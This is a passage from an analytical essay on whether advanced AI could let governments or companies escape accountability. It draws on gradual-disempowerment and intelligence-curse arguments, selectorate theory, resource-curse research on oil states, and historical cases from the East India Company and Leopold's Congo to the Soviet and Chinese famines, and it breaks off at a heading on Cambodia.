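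But being able to block a model does not give a government the ability to use it. The premise that restraint requires control of the same AI is therefore false for most regulation, including nearly everything now in force in Europe and the United States, though it is true of nationalisation.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a US national project in which the government might take over existing developers, build a project of its own or form a partnership with companies. To succeed, the government would probably also have to stop everyone else from developing the same technology. It could do this without a formal takeover. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government project could monopolise the computing power needed to train leading models, effectively banning their training anywhere else. Companies might keep their names and shareholders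 but have no independent business in advanced AI.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, reaches a similar conclusion but starts with the companies. In its scenario, governments that need growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies absorb large parts of the economy, such as energy and logistics, and then become partners of the security services. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. He argues that debate about AI focuses too much on whether people can control the systems and too little on who controls the people in charge of them.

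There are serious reasons to want a single project. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole developer would not have to cut corners on safety to beat a competitor, and that fewer people would have access to dangerous capabilities. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) accepts that keeping AI in a few trusted hands might reduce terrorism, but warns that this could become an overcorrection and entrench a totalitarian regime. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a purely national project too easy to misuse against democracy and discusses a US-led partnership of allies, with one computing cluster and several decision-makers. A partner could then object to an abuse, but the government hosting the cluster could seize it.

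The United States has nationalised a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly on nuclear material and the plants that made it, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. No president used the monopoly to stay in office. This precedent offers limited reassurance about AI, however, because nuclear weapons are almost useless for governing. Presidents could not use them to read a population's messages or do the work of a ministry, so they still needed millions of people to cooperate.

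Nationalisation can also be reversed while other institutions keep their power. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so, and he returned them. Controlling the mills did not help Truman resist the court. A president who controlled the country's only advanced AI might be able to resist, if the AI could replace the officials and soldiers who would otherwise obey the judges. The premise that nobody outside the government could stop it is false in today's democracies, but whether it stays false depends mostly on how far AI can replace those officials and soldiers.

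### Private rulers with the powers of a state

Supporters of regulation can make a strong case in reply that unchecked owners may be just as dangerous as unchecked officials, and history includes private rulers too.

After military victories in Bengal, the East India Company, a London trading company, obtained the right in 1765 to collect taxes there and in two neighbouring provinces. By 1803 it had an army of nearly 200,000 men. A drought in 1769 led to a famine, and Warren Hastings, the Company's governor of Bengal, reported in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Many historians now think the share was lower. Hastings also reported that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, and acknowledged that it had kept collections up by force. The Company's directors answered to shareholders in Britain, and the people of Bengal had no way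 to remove them.

The British government first gained real power over the East India Company when the Company ran short of money. In 1773, Parliament gave it a loan and imposed some supervision. Parliament set up a stronger board of control in 1784, and the Crown took over the government of India in 1858, more than ninety years after the Company began collecting Bengal's taxes. Indians were still not safe under the Crown, which they could not vote out either, and famines killed millions more of them.

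King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. His agents and the companies he licensed forced villagers to collect rubber. Soldiers took hostages and burned villages, and they cut off hands to prove that they had not wasted bullets. Nobody held a proper census before the 1920s, so estimates of the fall in population range from about one million to more than ten million. Missionaries, a British consul and campaigning journalists exposed the system, and in 1908 the Belgian parliament made Leopold give up the territory.

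Neither case is a pure example of private rule. The Company had a royal charter, and Leopold was a king whom other governments had recognised as the Congo's sovereign. But both ran their territories for private profit, and the results refute the idea that people are safe as long as the state stays out. The two cases also support the first premise of the case against government, because only governments were strong enough to take power away from these rulers.

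The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has compared Leopold's rule in Belgium with his rule in the Congo. Belgium had a parliament, a free press and courts, and during his reign it restricted child labour and gave every adult man the vote. In the Congo he faced no parliament and no voters, and he ruled through terror. His character cannot explain the difference, because he was the same man in both places. Racism and distance from Europe surely made the violence easier, but the limits on his power in Belgium explain a good deal of the difference.

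### Government as such or unchecked government

Bakunin opposed government as such and wanted free associations of people, organised from below, to replace every state. His followers would then need some other way to restrain a company whose AI systems could outwork and perhaps outfight any voluntary association. If the associations formed a force strong enough to do this, it would have much of the power that Bakunin objected to in a state.

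The other three writers had narrower targets. Djilas attacked a party that tolerated no opposition. Caplan recommends freedom for individuals and "heavy scrutiny for government" in the use of new technology, and many competing states that people and businesses can leave. Hayek wanted governments to act through general rules rather than case-by-case orders, and he insisted that his book did not argue against all reform. Their objections apply fully to a secret national AI project under one leader, but much less to a safety law that independent courts enforce and a new parliament can repeal.

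Hayek's preference for general rules also distinguishes between forms of regulation that otherwise look alike. If a law forbids any company from releasing a model that fails a published test, officials have little room to grant favours. But if a minister decides which companies may train large models, companies will offer him money or obedience in return for permission. American chip export controls are closer to the second kind, which helps explain why Nvidia lobbied for months.

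## The case that governments stop serving people whose work they no longer need

General rules protect people only while officials have some reason to obey them. A third group of writers argues that much of this reason is economic and would disappear if AI did the citizens' work. Officials could then gradually lose interest in the people they govern, even if nobody seized power and the same parliament and ministries stayed in place.

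In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways people influence a state. People influence it deliberately when they vote or protest, and without trying because the state needs workers to tax, clerks to run its offices and a population that obeys most laws voluntarily. The authors suspect that this unintended influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because no state has ever existed without it. They also think it helps explain why rulers built schools and widened the vote. In South Korea and Taiwan, for example, autocratic governments had to invest in education, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

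If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from what they produce, and a government would gain little from educating a child. If they also drafted laws and ran offices, citizens might no longer understand the rules they live under. Governments would still have ordinary reasons to automate, because AI systems may cost less than clerks and do not take bribes, and a country that refused to use them could fall behind its rivals. Services might even improve for a while, with less crime and quicker decisions, while elections had less and less influence on what the government does.

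Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future with today's rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or minerals rather than taxes on their people's work. Many of these states neglect their people, because better schools do not increase oil production. Drago and Laine expect AI to give every government similar incentives. They write that parents may still want human teachers, but nobody powerful would gain from paying for schools. A country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might also fall behind countries that did not. Their examples of rentier states include the Democratic Republic of Congo, where almost three quarters of the people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, despite minerals worth over $24 trillion. This example is weak because most of those minerals are still in the ground and decades of war would have kept the country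 poor anyway.

Adam Smith wrote that we get our dinner from the butcher's regard for his own interest, not from his benevolence. People with nothing to sell could rely only on benevolence. Suppose the government taxes a company with an automated workforce and gives the money to unemployed citizens, who spend it on the company's products. The company has in effect given those products away. It would do better to trade with other owners of machines, so it has a reason to lobby against the tax.

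The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, accepts part of this. He agrees that democracies share wealth partly because a strong economy needs educated and fairly free workers, and that cheap AI labour would remove this reason. But he thinks it "pretty likely" that governments would step in anyway. Voters who reject wealth taxes while capitalism still drives growth might feel differently about taxing immortal billionaires who do no work. He suggests that the White House could keep democracy in charge by asking AI companies to make their models obey the government over the company. This would protect voters from the companies, but it would also give officials the kind of control that people who fear the government are most eager to deny them.

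### Two theories of why rulers share

Two theories in political science explain why selfish rulers share wealth or power. Neither was about AI, and neither makes citizens' work the main reason.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) why the rich in nineteenth-century Europe let the poor vote, when they could expect the poor to vote for higher taxes. They argued that the poor could sometimes threaten revolution, for example in a slump or after a lost war. The rich could promise to share their wealth, but everyone knew they might break the promise once the danger passed. Giving the poor the vote made the promise believable, because the poor could then set taxes in quieter years too. When Lord Grey's government widened the British electorate in 1832, he said his aim was to prevent the need for revolution.

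The economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this on European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments were more likely to extend the vote when revolutions had broken out nearby. But fear of revolt cannot explain every extension. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when nobody there expected them to revolt.

The theory implies that if AI made revolt hopeless, an autocracy with automated surveillance and policing would have no reason to give anyone the vote. A democracy would be safer because its people already have the vote, but Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that the rich may support a coup when they would lose more under democracy than from the coup. AI could reduce their losses from a coup.

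Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who compared Leopold's rule in Belgium and the Congo, set out the other theory with three co-authors in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In this theory, every ruler depends on a winning coalition, the people whose support he must keep to stay in power. It may be a few hundred generals and party bosses in a dictatorship, and it is millions of voters in a democracy. The size of the coalition determines the cheapest way to please it. A ruler with $1 billion to spend can give each of 1,000 supporters $1 million. With 10 million supporters he could give each only $100, so he does better to build roads and hospitals that all of them can use.

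On this theory, people matter to a ruler because he needs their support, whether or not they work. A democracy that lived entirely on taxes from AI companies would still have a large coalition and still build hospitals. The danger would come from anything that let the ruler manage with fewer supporters, such as rigged elections or an army that no longer needed soldiers.

### A model of a ruler's choice

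The labour argument is easier to judge with a small model. None of these authors uses it, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a ruler cares only about money. He spends an amount g on schools and clinics, which make people more productive, though each extra unit of spending helps less than the one before. Machines produce A whatever he does. The economy's total output is A + 2a√g, where a is the weight of human work. The ruler taxes output at a fixed rate t and keeps what he does not spend, so he chooses g to maximise:

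t(A + 2a√g) − g

An extra unit of spending costs the ruler 1 and brings in ta/√g in extra tax. He stops spending when the two are equal, which gives √g = ta, or g = (ta)². Halving the weight of human work therefore cuts spending on citizens to a quarter. Machine output does not appear in this formula, so the ruler can become much richer without spending more on citizens.

A binding election changes this. If voters remove any ruler who keeps tax money for himself, he has to spend all of it on them. The table uses a tax rate of 40 per cent.

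| Weight of human work (a) | Machine output (A) | Spending by the selfish ruler | What he keeps | Spending under a binding election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 16 | 56 | 132 |
| 5 | 200 | 4 | 84 | 125 |
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

In the last row, nobody's work is worth anything. The selfish ruler spends nothing, but the elected one spends 120, almost as much as before.

The effect of a credible revolt falls between these two. If people in the last row's example will revolt unless the ruler pays them, and a revolt has a one in four chance of losing him everything, he would pay up to 30, a quarter of his revenue, to prevent it. If automated policing cut the rebels' chances to one in twenty, he would pay no more than 6. The amount he is willing to pay rises as machines bring in more revenue and falls as policing improves.

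The model leaves out conviction, pity and hatred, which also motivate real rulers. It assumes that the election stays binding when voters can no longer strike or fight, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

### Oil and democracy

No state has yet funded itself mainly from AI, so the best available evidence comes from states that fund themselves mainly from oil. Political scientists have argued about that evidence for 25 years.

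Michael Ross began the modern debate with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. He proposed three explanations: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for police and soldiers, and it makes a country rich without the education and varied jobs that usually help people to organise.

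This method is weak because it mostly compares countries with each other. Saudi Arabia is less democratic than Denmark, but it was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in many of their tests greater reliance went with slightly more democracy.

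Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the two centuries should not be treated as a single period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil industry in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to pay far more. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after this change, they found that oil had hindered moves to democracy only afterwards. Their explanation is plausible, because oil cannot free a government from depending on its people while a foreign company keeps the money. But it leaves a much shorter period to study, in which a few Middle Eastern monarchies strongly influence the result. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that events particular to the Middle East and North Africa explain what others had mistaken for a worldwide effect.

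Part of the disagreement disappears when researchers study autocracies and democracies separately. In data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, greater dependence on resources makes an autocracy less likely to become democratic but has no clear effect on whether a democracy survives. *Politics of the resource curse*, a later review by Ross, also concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens, 2013) explains why the order of events might matter. In its model, leaders who faced no restraints before the money arrived have little reason to create any afterwards.

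There is fairly good evidence that oil has helped autocrats keep power in recent decades, though perhaps only in some regions. The evidence that it destroys democracies is weak, despite exceptions such as Venezuela, which was a democracy for four decades before Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro used oil money to help dismantle it.

### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

When Norway found large oil reserves in 1969, it had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years, with honest officials and a critical press. Oil has not made its governments hard to remove. Voters replaced them in 1981, 2005, 2013 and 2021, among other years. In 2001, when the country was richer than it had ever been, the governing Labour Party had its worst result since 1924, partly because the state's wealth had led voters to demand better services.

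Drago and Laine regard Norway as an excellently governed country that few others could copy. But it is an imperfect test of their argument, because Norway never stopped needing its people. By their figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Much of the rest comes from taxes on Norwegians' work and spending, and the state invests most of its oil income in a fund instead of using it to replace those taxes. Drago and Laine suggest that a country has the intelligence curse when its revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo than that of a typical rich country, where taxes on companies bring in about 11.5 per cent. This would be a poor warning sign, because it would flag Norway, where the state still depends on its people's work.

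The Gulf monarchies are a harder test. They give citizens free health care and schooling, subsidised housing and, often, government jobs with little to do, even though they have no elections that could remove a ruler and most of them hardly tax their citizens' incomes. On Drago and Laine's reasoning, they should neglect their people.

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, think some resource-rich autocrats provide welfare because they fear rebellion. They compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. They think Oman did better because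 Sultan Qaboos came to power during a left-wing rebellion and used welfare to win people away from it.

They then tested the idea on countries around the world. In oil states where an organised mass movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil states without such a threat. Separatist movements did not have this effect, since better schools do not satisfy people who want their own country. Threats to the central government also did not have this effect in states without oil, which struggle to pay for both soldiers and schools. Responses to the Arab protests of early 2011 fit the theory too. The Saudi king announced more than $100 billion in new spending, while Bahrain, which has much less oil, crushed its protests with the help of Saudi troops.

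Drago and Laine object that a ruler who shares out of fear could return to repression, and that AI would let him detect almost any rebellion early. Eibl and Hertog in effect answer the first point by arguing that welfare is hard to withdraw once people have it, because cuts give opponents something to unite against. Their evidence supports this for ordinary dictatorships, but it can't show whether the same would hold for a ruler with such AI, because every ruler they studied still had reason to think a rebellion might succeed.

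Gulf welfare also excludes most of the people who do the work. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They build towers and staff hospitals, but they cannot vote, rarely become citizens and can lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs. In Kuwait, around 100,000 stateless people also lack many benefits of citizenship, though many of their families have lived there for generations.

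The Gulf states complicate the claim that governments serve people whose work they need. Their rulers need migrants' work far more than citizens' work, yet they treat citizens much better. They can deport a migrant who complains and hire another from abroad, but they can't readily do the same with citizens. Being useful seems to give people power only if the ruler cannot easily replace them. The comparison also offers some hope, since it shows that a ruler may support people for decades without needing their work. But the citizens are a small, privileged minority whose benefits depend partly on excluding everyone else.

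### How far AI resembles oil

Ross cites the economist Hazem Beblawi, who defines a rentier state as one in which foreigners pay for a resource, the money goes directly to the state, and only a few people help produce the resource.

AI clearly fits the last condition, since a few companies with small workforces could produce a large share of a country's income. It fits the others less well. American AI companies sell a lot to American businesses, which in turn sell to American consumers, so mass unemployment would shrink the AI companies' own market unless machine owners traded mainly with one another. AI income also goes to companies first, so a government would have to tax it. That may be harder than taxing oil, which the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes as the easiest industry to tax, because an AI company can shift its profits or build its next data centre in another country,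 while an oilfield has to stay where it is.

If Andersen and Ross are right that oil began to help autocrats stay in power only when governments captured the revenue, AI would not let a government stop depending on its people until the government could tax or own it. Before then, the greater danger would be companies rich enough to influence the government. A tax on AI profits would reduce that danger but make the state less dependent on its workers, so the tax would be safest where voters could still remove the officials who spend the revenue.

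AI could also be much worse than oil. A state that lives on oil still needs policemen, tax inspectors and people to run its hospitals and ports, whereas AI could replace them. Oil also runs out or loses value, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine point to Saudi Arabia, which has tried to change how it treats women while it diversifies. A government living on AI might never need to diversify. However, an AI model loses its value quickly when competitors release better ones, so its owner has to keep investing and cannot simply collect the income.

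Another difference is that most oil autocracies were autocracies before they produced oil, while many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, a democracy. If the history of oil is a guide, the United States has a good chance of remaining a democracy as it becomes rich from AI, and China has become less likely to turn into one.

### The dispute over England's enclosures

AI might compete with people for the land they live on, which oil states have rarely wanted. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI systems used land and energy more profitably than people, prices could rise until people struggled to afford necessities, even in a growing economy. The enclosure of English common land is a possible precedent.

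For centuries, many English villagers could graze animals and gather fuel on land they did not own. Landowners ended these rights, at first mostly by private agreement or pressure and later through Parliament. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed around 5,200 enclosure acts, which covered about a fifth of England. Landowners dominated Parliament for most of this period, and most villagers could not vote.

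Historians disagree about how much enclosure hurt the poor. Marx described it as robbery that drove peasants into the factories. The economic historian J. D. Chambers replied in 1953 that the population of enclosed villages usually grew, because hedges, ditches and new crops needed more workers. Jeanette Neeson, in *Commoners* (1993), argued that common rights had been worth a lot to people with little land, and that losing them left families dependent on wages. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer estimated in 2022 that enclosed parishes had crop yields about 45 per cent higher by 1830, but also more unequal landholding. These findings are compatible, since enclosure probably made farming more productive and also left many villagers less independent.

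The case supports the fear that a legislature of owners will take resources from people who cannot vote. But it does not show what happens to people whose work has no value, because the villagers' work still had some. English parishes paid relief to the poor, which cost about 2 per cent of national income by the early nineteenth century. The historian George Boyer argues that farmers supported this system partly because it kept workers in the village through the winter until the farmers needed them for the harvest. In 1834 Parliament made relief much harsher, two years after a reform that extended the vote to many middle-class men but not to the labourers who needed relief.

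### People who vote but do not work

Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, a large group whose work they do not need. Rich countries spend an average of about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, and politicians who try to cut them often lose elections. Pensioners cannot strike and are unlikely to fight in a revolution, so this supports the selectorate theory over the view that governments look after only useful people. It is also encouraging evidence for a basic income. But pensioners worked earlier in life, their children are still working and expect pensions too, and no country has tried to support nearly everyone this way.

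Law may also have more power than the labour argument implies. Owners of machines depend on the state too, because a data centre belongs to a company only as long as courts recognise the company's title and police remove trespassers. If elected officials kept control of the state's AI systems, those systems might enforce a tax more reliably than human officials do. But they would enforce a dictator's orders just as reliably, so the advantage depends on democracy surviving until the systems are in use.

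Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, as when rich companies buy influence that makes them richer. People resist too, and often act on what they expect before it happens. A population that expected to lose its jobs and its influence could organise while it still had both. American voters, many of whom cared about AI, may have begun to do so in the elections of November 2026.

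Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of automation. Jedlička is right that they say little about how people might organise against this, and wealthy industries have lost such fights before. But organising helps only if people notice early, since a strike achieves little once the employer no longer needs workers. He also expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, so resistance might slow the process without making it peaceful.

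## How communist redistribution led to mass death

Most of the people who starved under Stalin and Mao were farm workers, and their governments needed their work. About 80 per cent of Chinese people worked in agriculture in the late 1950s, and Soviet leaders planned to pay for new factories with the grain that peasants grew. These famines count against the idea that governments look after people whose work they need.

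Communist governments seized property and, at the same time, made the state the only real supplier of food and work and removed every court, election and newspaper that could have stopped them. If the seizures caused the deaths, any plan to take AI companies from their owners would be dangerous in itself. If the state's monopoly or the lack of checks caused the deaths, the danger would depend more on what a government did with the companies afterwards and who could stop it.

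### The Soviet Union, 1929–33

Russian peasants took over the landlords' estates during the revolution of 1917, and for most of the 1920s they farmed for themselves and sold their surplus. Stalin began forcing them into collective farms in late 1929. These farms took their land, animals and tools, and the state required each region to deliver a set amount of grain, called a procurement quota. By the summer of 1932 more than 60 per cent of rural households belonged to collective farms.

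Dekulakisation removed the peasants most likely to resist. A kulak was supposed to be a rich peasant, but officials used the word for almost anyone who opposed collectivisation. In January 1930 the Politburo, the small committee that ran the party, told each region how many families to remove. The police exiled about two million people to Siberia and other remote places, where hundreds of thousands died of hunger, cold and disease. Peasants who expected to lose their animals ate them or let them starve. According to figures cited in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024), the number of horses fell by 42 per cent and the number of cattle by 40 per cent between 1929 and 1932. This left farms with less pulling power and manure, and villages with fewer animals to eat after a bad harvest.

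Officials exaggerated the published harvest figures, so Markevich and his colleagues worked out the true harvests from planning documents that the government had kept secret. In Ukraine the harvest fell from 23.2 million tons in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932. The state took 7.7 million tons in 1930 and 4.2 million in 1932, so its share rose from a third to nearly half. In 1932 this left rural Ukrainians with about half a kilogram of grain per person per day, when they needed almost 0.8. They would have had a full kilogram if the state had taken nothing.

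The 1932 harvest could also have fed Ukraine's cities, but only just. It came to 0.79 kilograms per person per day, and normal storage losses would have used up the margin over estimated need. That estimate was generous, though, because it allowed for heavy work and not just survival. The other Soviet republics had enough grain of their own.

Research by Natalya Naumenko, summarised in Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine*, points to collectivisation rather than the weather, which some historians blame for much of the fall in the harvest. She found that weather did not predict the fall in Ukraine, and that among districts with similar land and weather, more people died in the more collectivised ones. One likely reason is that officials could take grain more easily from a collective farm's barn than from hundreds of separate households.

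Soviet leaders received bad news but treated it as disloyalty. In August 1932 Stalin wrote that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the grain quotas, and that the government could lose Ukraine. He lowered the quotas, but not by enough, and sent two of his closest deputies to collect grain in Ukraine and the North Caucasus. In December the Politburo accused Ukrainian nationalists in the party of sabotage. In May 1933, with the famine at its worst, Stalin told the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the state. A local official who reported hunger therefore risked arrest as a saboteur.

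The peasants could neither protest nor leave. If a village missed its quota, officials could seize its other food, stop deliveries of goods and deport families. Under a law of August 1932, courts could impose death or ten years in a camp for stealing from a collective farm, even for a few ears of grain. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to fleeing peasants. The aid it sent to Ukraine in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person per day.

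Estimates of famine deaths across the Soviet Union run from 5 million to 10.8 million. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft put the number at 5.5 to 6.5 million, Robert Conquest at 7 million, and the Russian demographers Polyakov and Zhiromskaya at 7.2 to 10.8 million. For Ukraine alone, France Meslé and her co-authors estimate 2.6 million deaths, while Omelian Rudnytskyi and his co-authors estimate 3.9 million. The estimates differ mainly because officials failed to record many deaths.

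Grain production in the worst-hit areas recovered by 1936, but their rural population had not recovered by 1939. Markevich and colleagues found that the Soviet government sent these areas many more tractors after the famine, probably to make up for the workers who had died. Stalin needed peasants' work, but he could replace part of it with machines.

### The dispute over genocide in Ukraine

Under the UN Genocide Convention of 1948, killing is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who invented the word, called Soviet policy in Ukraine a classic example in a 1953 speech, referring to the destruction of Ukrainian priests and intellectuals as well as the famine. The European Parliament recognised the famine as genocide in 2022. People who share this view point to the closed border and the decree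 against Ukrainian nationalists as signs of intent.

On the other side, the historian Stephen Kotkin notes that nobody has found direct evidence that Stalin meant to starve Ukrainians. Davies and Wheatcroft think more people died in Ukraine because it was a farming region that had bad weather. Parts of Russia also starved, as did Kazakhstan, where the state took the herds that people lived on and 1 to 1.5 million died. By most estimates, a larger share of Kazakhs died than of any other Soviet nationality. Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) did more than any other book to spread in the West the idea that the famine was deliberate. But Conquest later told Davies and Wheatcroft that he did not believe Stalin had caused the famine on purpose. He thought Stalin could have prevented it but put other interests first.

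Markevich and colleagues tested whether Soviet policy was biased against Ukrainians. They collected data on deaths, harvests and quotas in 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, and checked whether death rates in 1933 were highest where harvests were poorest or where Ukrainians made up the largest share of the population. The size of the harvest made no clear difference. But their model predicts 51 more deaths per 1,000 people in a wholly Ukrainian province than in a province with no Ukrainians and the same weather. The death rate in an ordinary year was about 21 per 1,000. The pattern also appears among the Ukrainians of Russia and Belarus, and among districts within a single province. It does not appear in the famine of 1892, so it probably does not reflect a lasting weakness of Ukrainian farming.

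They also found a likely cause. The state took a share of the harvest that was 18 percentage points higher in a wholly Ukrainian province than in one without Ukrainians. The planning quotas published in 1928 already had a smaller bias of the same kind. They estimate that 92 per cent of the famine deaths in Ukraine would not have happened if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as others, and that unequal grain collection accounts for about half of this effect.

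This is strong evidence against the view that Ukrainians died only because they lived in farming regions. The study has two main limits. Nobody recorded deaths by nationality, so it infers the victims' nationality from where they lived. It also leaves out Kazakhstan for lack of reliable data, so its finding that other minorities suffered no similar bias does not cover the Kazakhs.

The study doesn't settle the question of genocide either, because a biased quota does not prove intent to kill. Planners in 1928 expected much larger harvests, which would have left Ukrainians poorer than others but alive. Markevich and colleagues still hold the regime responsible and say the open question is when it decided to let Ukrainians die. They suggest that it wanted to break the peasants who resisted collectivisation most, though their evidence that Ukrainians resisted more is statistically weak. Even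 if they are right, lawyers could disagree about whether Stalin attacked Ukrainians as a nation or as rebels. Either was easy for him because the state decided how much food each district kept.

### China, 1947–61

The Chinese Communists began by taking land from landlords between 1947 and 1952 and giving it to poorer families as private property, which many peasants welcomed. Party teams held village meetings where people accused their landlords, and crowds or officials killed many of the accused. Philip Short, a biographer of Mao, thinks at least a million people died. There was no great famine, and harvests grew almost every year until 1957.

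The party then took the land back from the peasants. It made the state the only legal buyer of grain in 1953 and moved farmers into cooperatives. In 1958 it merged these into huge communes as part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise within a few years. Families lost their land, animals and private stores of grain, and had to eat in communal kitchens. The government also stopped peasants from moving elsewhere.

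About seven men on the party's Standing Committee made nearly all the decisions about how much grain to take. According to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), they set quotas at the start of the year, but verifying a harvest often took more than twelve months, so they relied on results from two or more years earlier. A political purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians. Leaders in Beijing also distrusted local officials' reports, because officials sometimes overstated the harvest to please their superiors and sometimes understated it so that their villages could keep more.

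Some leaders understood the danger. Mao had warned party members in 1957 against repeating Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the possibility of famine at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao dismissed him and began a new purge, after which few officials dared to report shortages. In the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues studied, the harvest fell by 13 per cent that year, but the state's share of it rose from 19 to 24 per cent.

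Guards and censors obstructed people who tried to flee or ask for help. In Xinyang, a prefecture of about eight million people, around a million died, according to the journalist Yang Jisheng. Officials there blocked the roads, and the post office held back some 12,000 letters. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when a large share of the victims had already died. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, used up 30 million tons of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported.

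Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter. The demographer Judith Banister estimated 30 million and Yang 36 million. Dikötter thinks at least 2.5 million of the victims died from beatings or torture rather than hunger.

### Grain quotas and ambitious officials

Meng and colleagues calculated that the countryside as a whole kept enough grain in 1959 to give each person 2,329 calories a day, almost three times what people needed to survive. Millions still starved, which could have happened only if some places had far less grain than others. The researchers also found that more people died in the regions that normally grew more food, the opposite of what one would expect in a market economy.

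They explain this with an invented country made up of a fertile region, a poorer region and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food to survive. One year in five, harvests are 20 per cent smaller than normal. Officials therefore expect an average harvest of 240 tons from the fertile region and 163 from the poorer one, a total of 403. To give everyone an equal share, about 134 tons, they set fixed quotas of 106 tons for the fertile region and 29 for the poorer one.

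| | Normal harvest | Left after the quota | Poor harvest | Left after the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile region | 250 | 144 | 200 | 94 |
| Poorer region | 170 | 141 | 136 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 134 | 0 | 134 |

In the poor year the country still has 336 tons of food and needs only 300, but people in the fertile region starve because its harvest falls by more tons than the poorer region's and the quota does not change. Officials can cause this without wanting to hurt anyone, just by being slow to learn about the harvest and collecting the quota regardless.

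To see how much this mattered in China, Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest officials would have expected from each province, based on its harvest two years earlier and its recent growth. They compared this with their own estimate of the actual harvest for each year from 1954 to 1964. Death rates were normal where the harvest met expectations and generally rose as it fell further short. Meng and colleagues conclude that inflexible quotas explain between 32 and 43 per cent of the famine deaths. Their sample omits Sichuan, where perhaps eight to ten million people died. Because Sichuan is very fertile, including it might well have strengthened their case.

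More than half of the deaths therefore need another explanation, and one possibility is the ambition of provincial officials. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. Alternate members took about 3 per cent more excess grain, and the excess death rate in their provinces was about 1.1 per 1,000 people higher. The paper attributed nearly 17 per cent of the excess death rate to political rank alone.

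These figures may be wrong. In a notice about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), the editors of the American Political Science Review, which published the article, warned that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. Kung and Chen say the original data are no longer available. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) re-examined the question by comparing officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members, and found an even larger difference. Officials plausibly took more grain to win promotion, but nobody can say with confidence how many deaths this caused. The doubts barely affect the research on quotas. Meng and colleagues used some of Kung and Chen's data to control for political radicalism, but they found a similar result, 43 per cent, without that control.

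Meng and colleagues also suggested that inflexible quotas might explain the Soviet famine. Nancy Qian, one of those colleagues, later found with Markevich and Naumenko that a Soviet province's death rate did not depend on how much grain it grew, once they accounted for its share of Ukrainians. Slow information may explain much of the Chinese famine, but in the Soviet Union deliberate choices about whom to take grain from seem to have mattered more.

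### Cambodia, 1975–79

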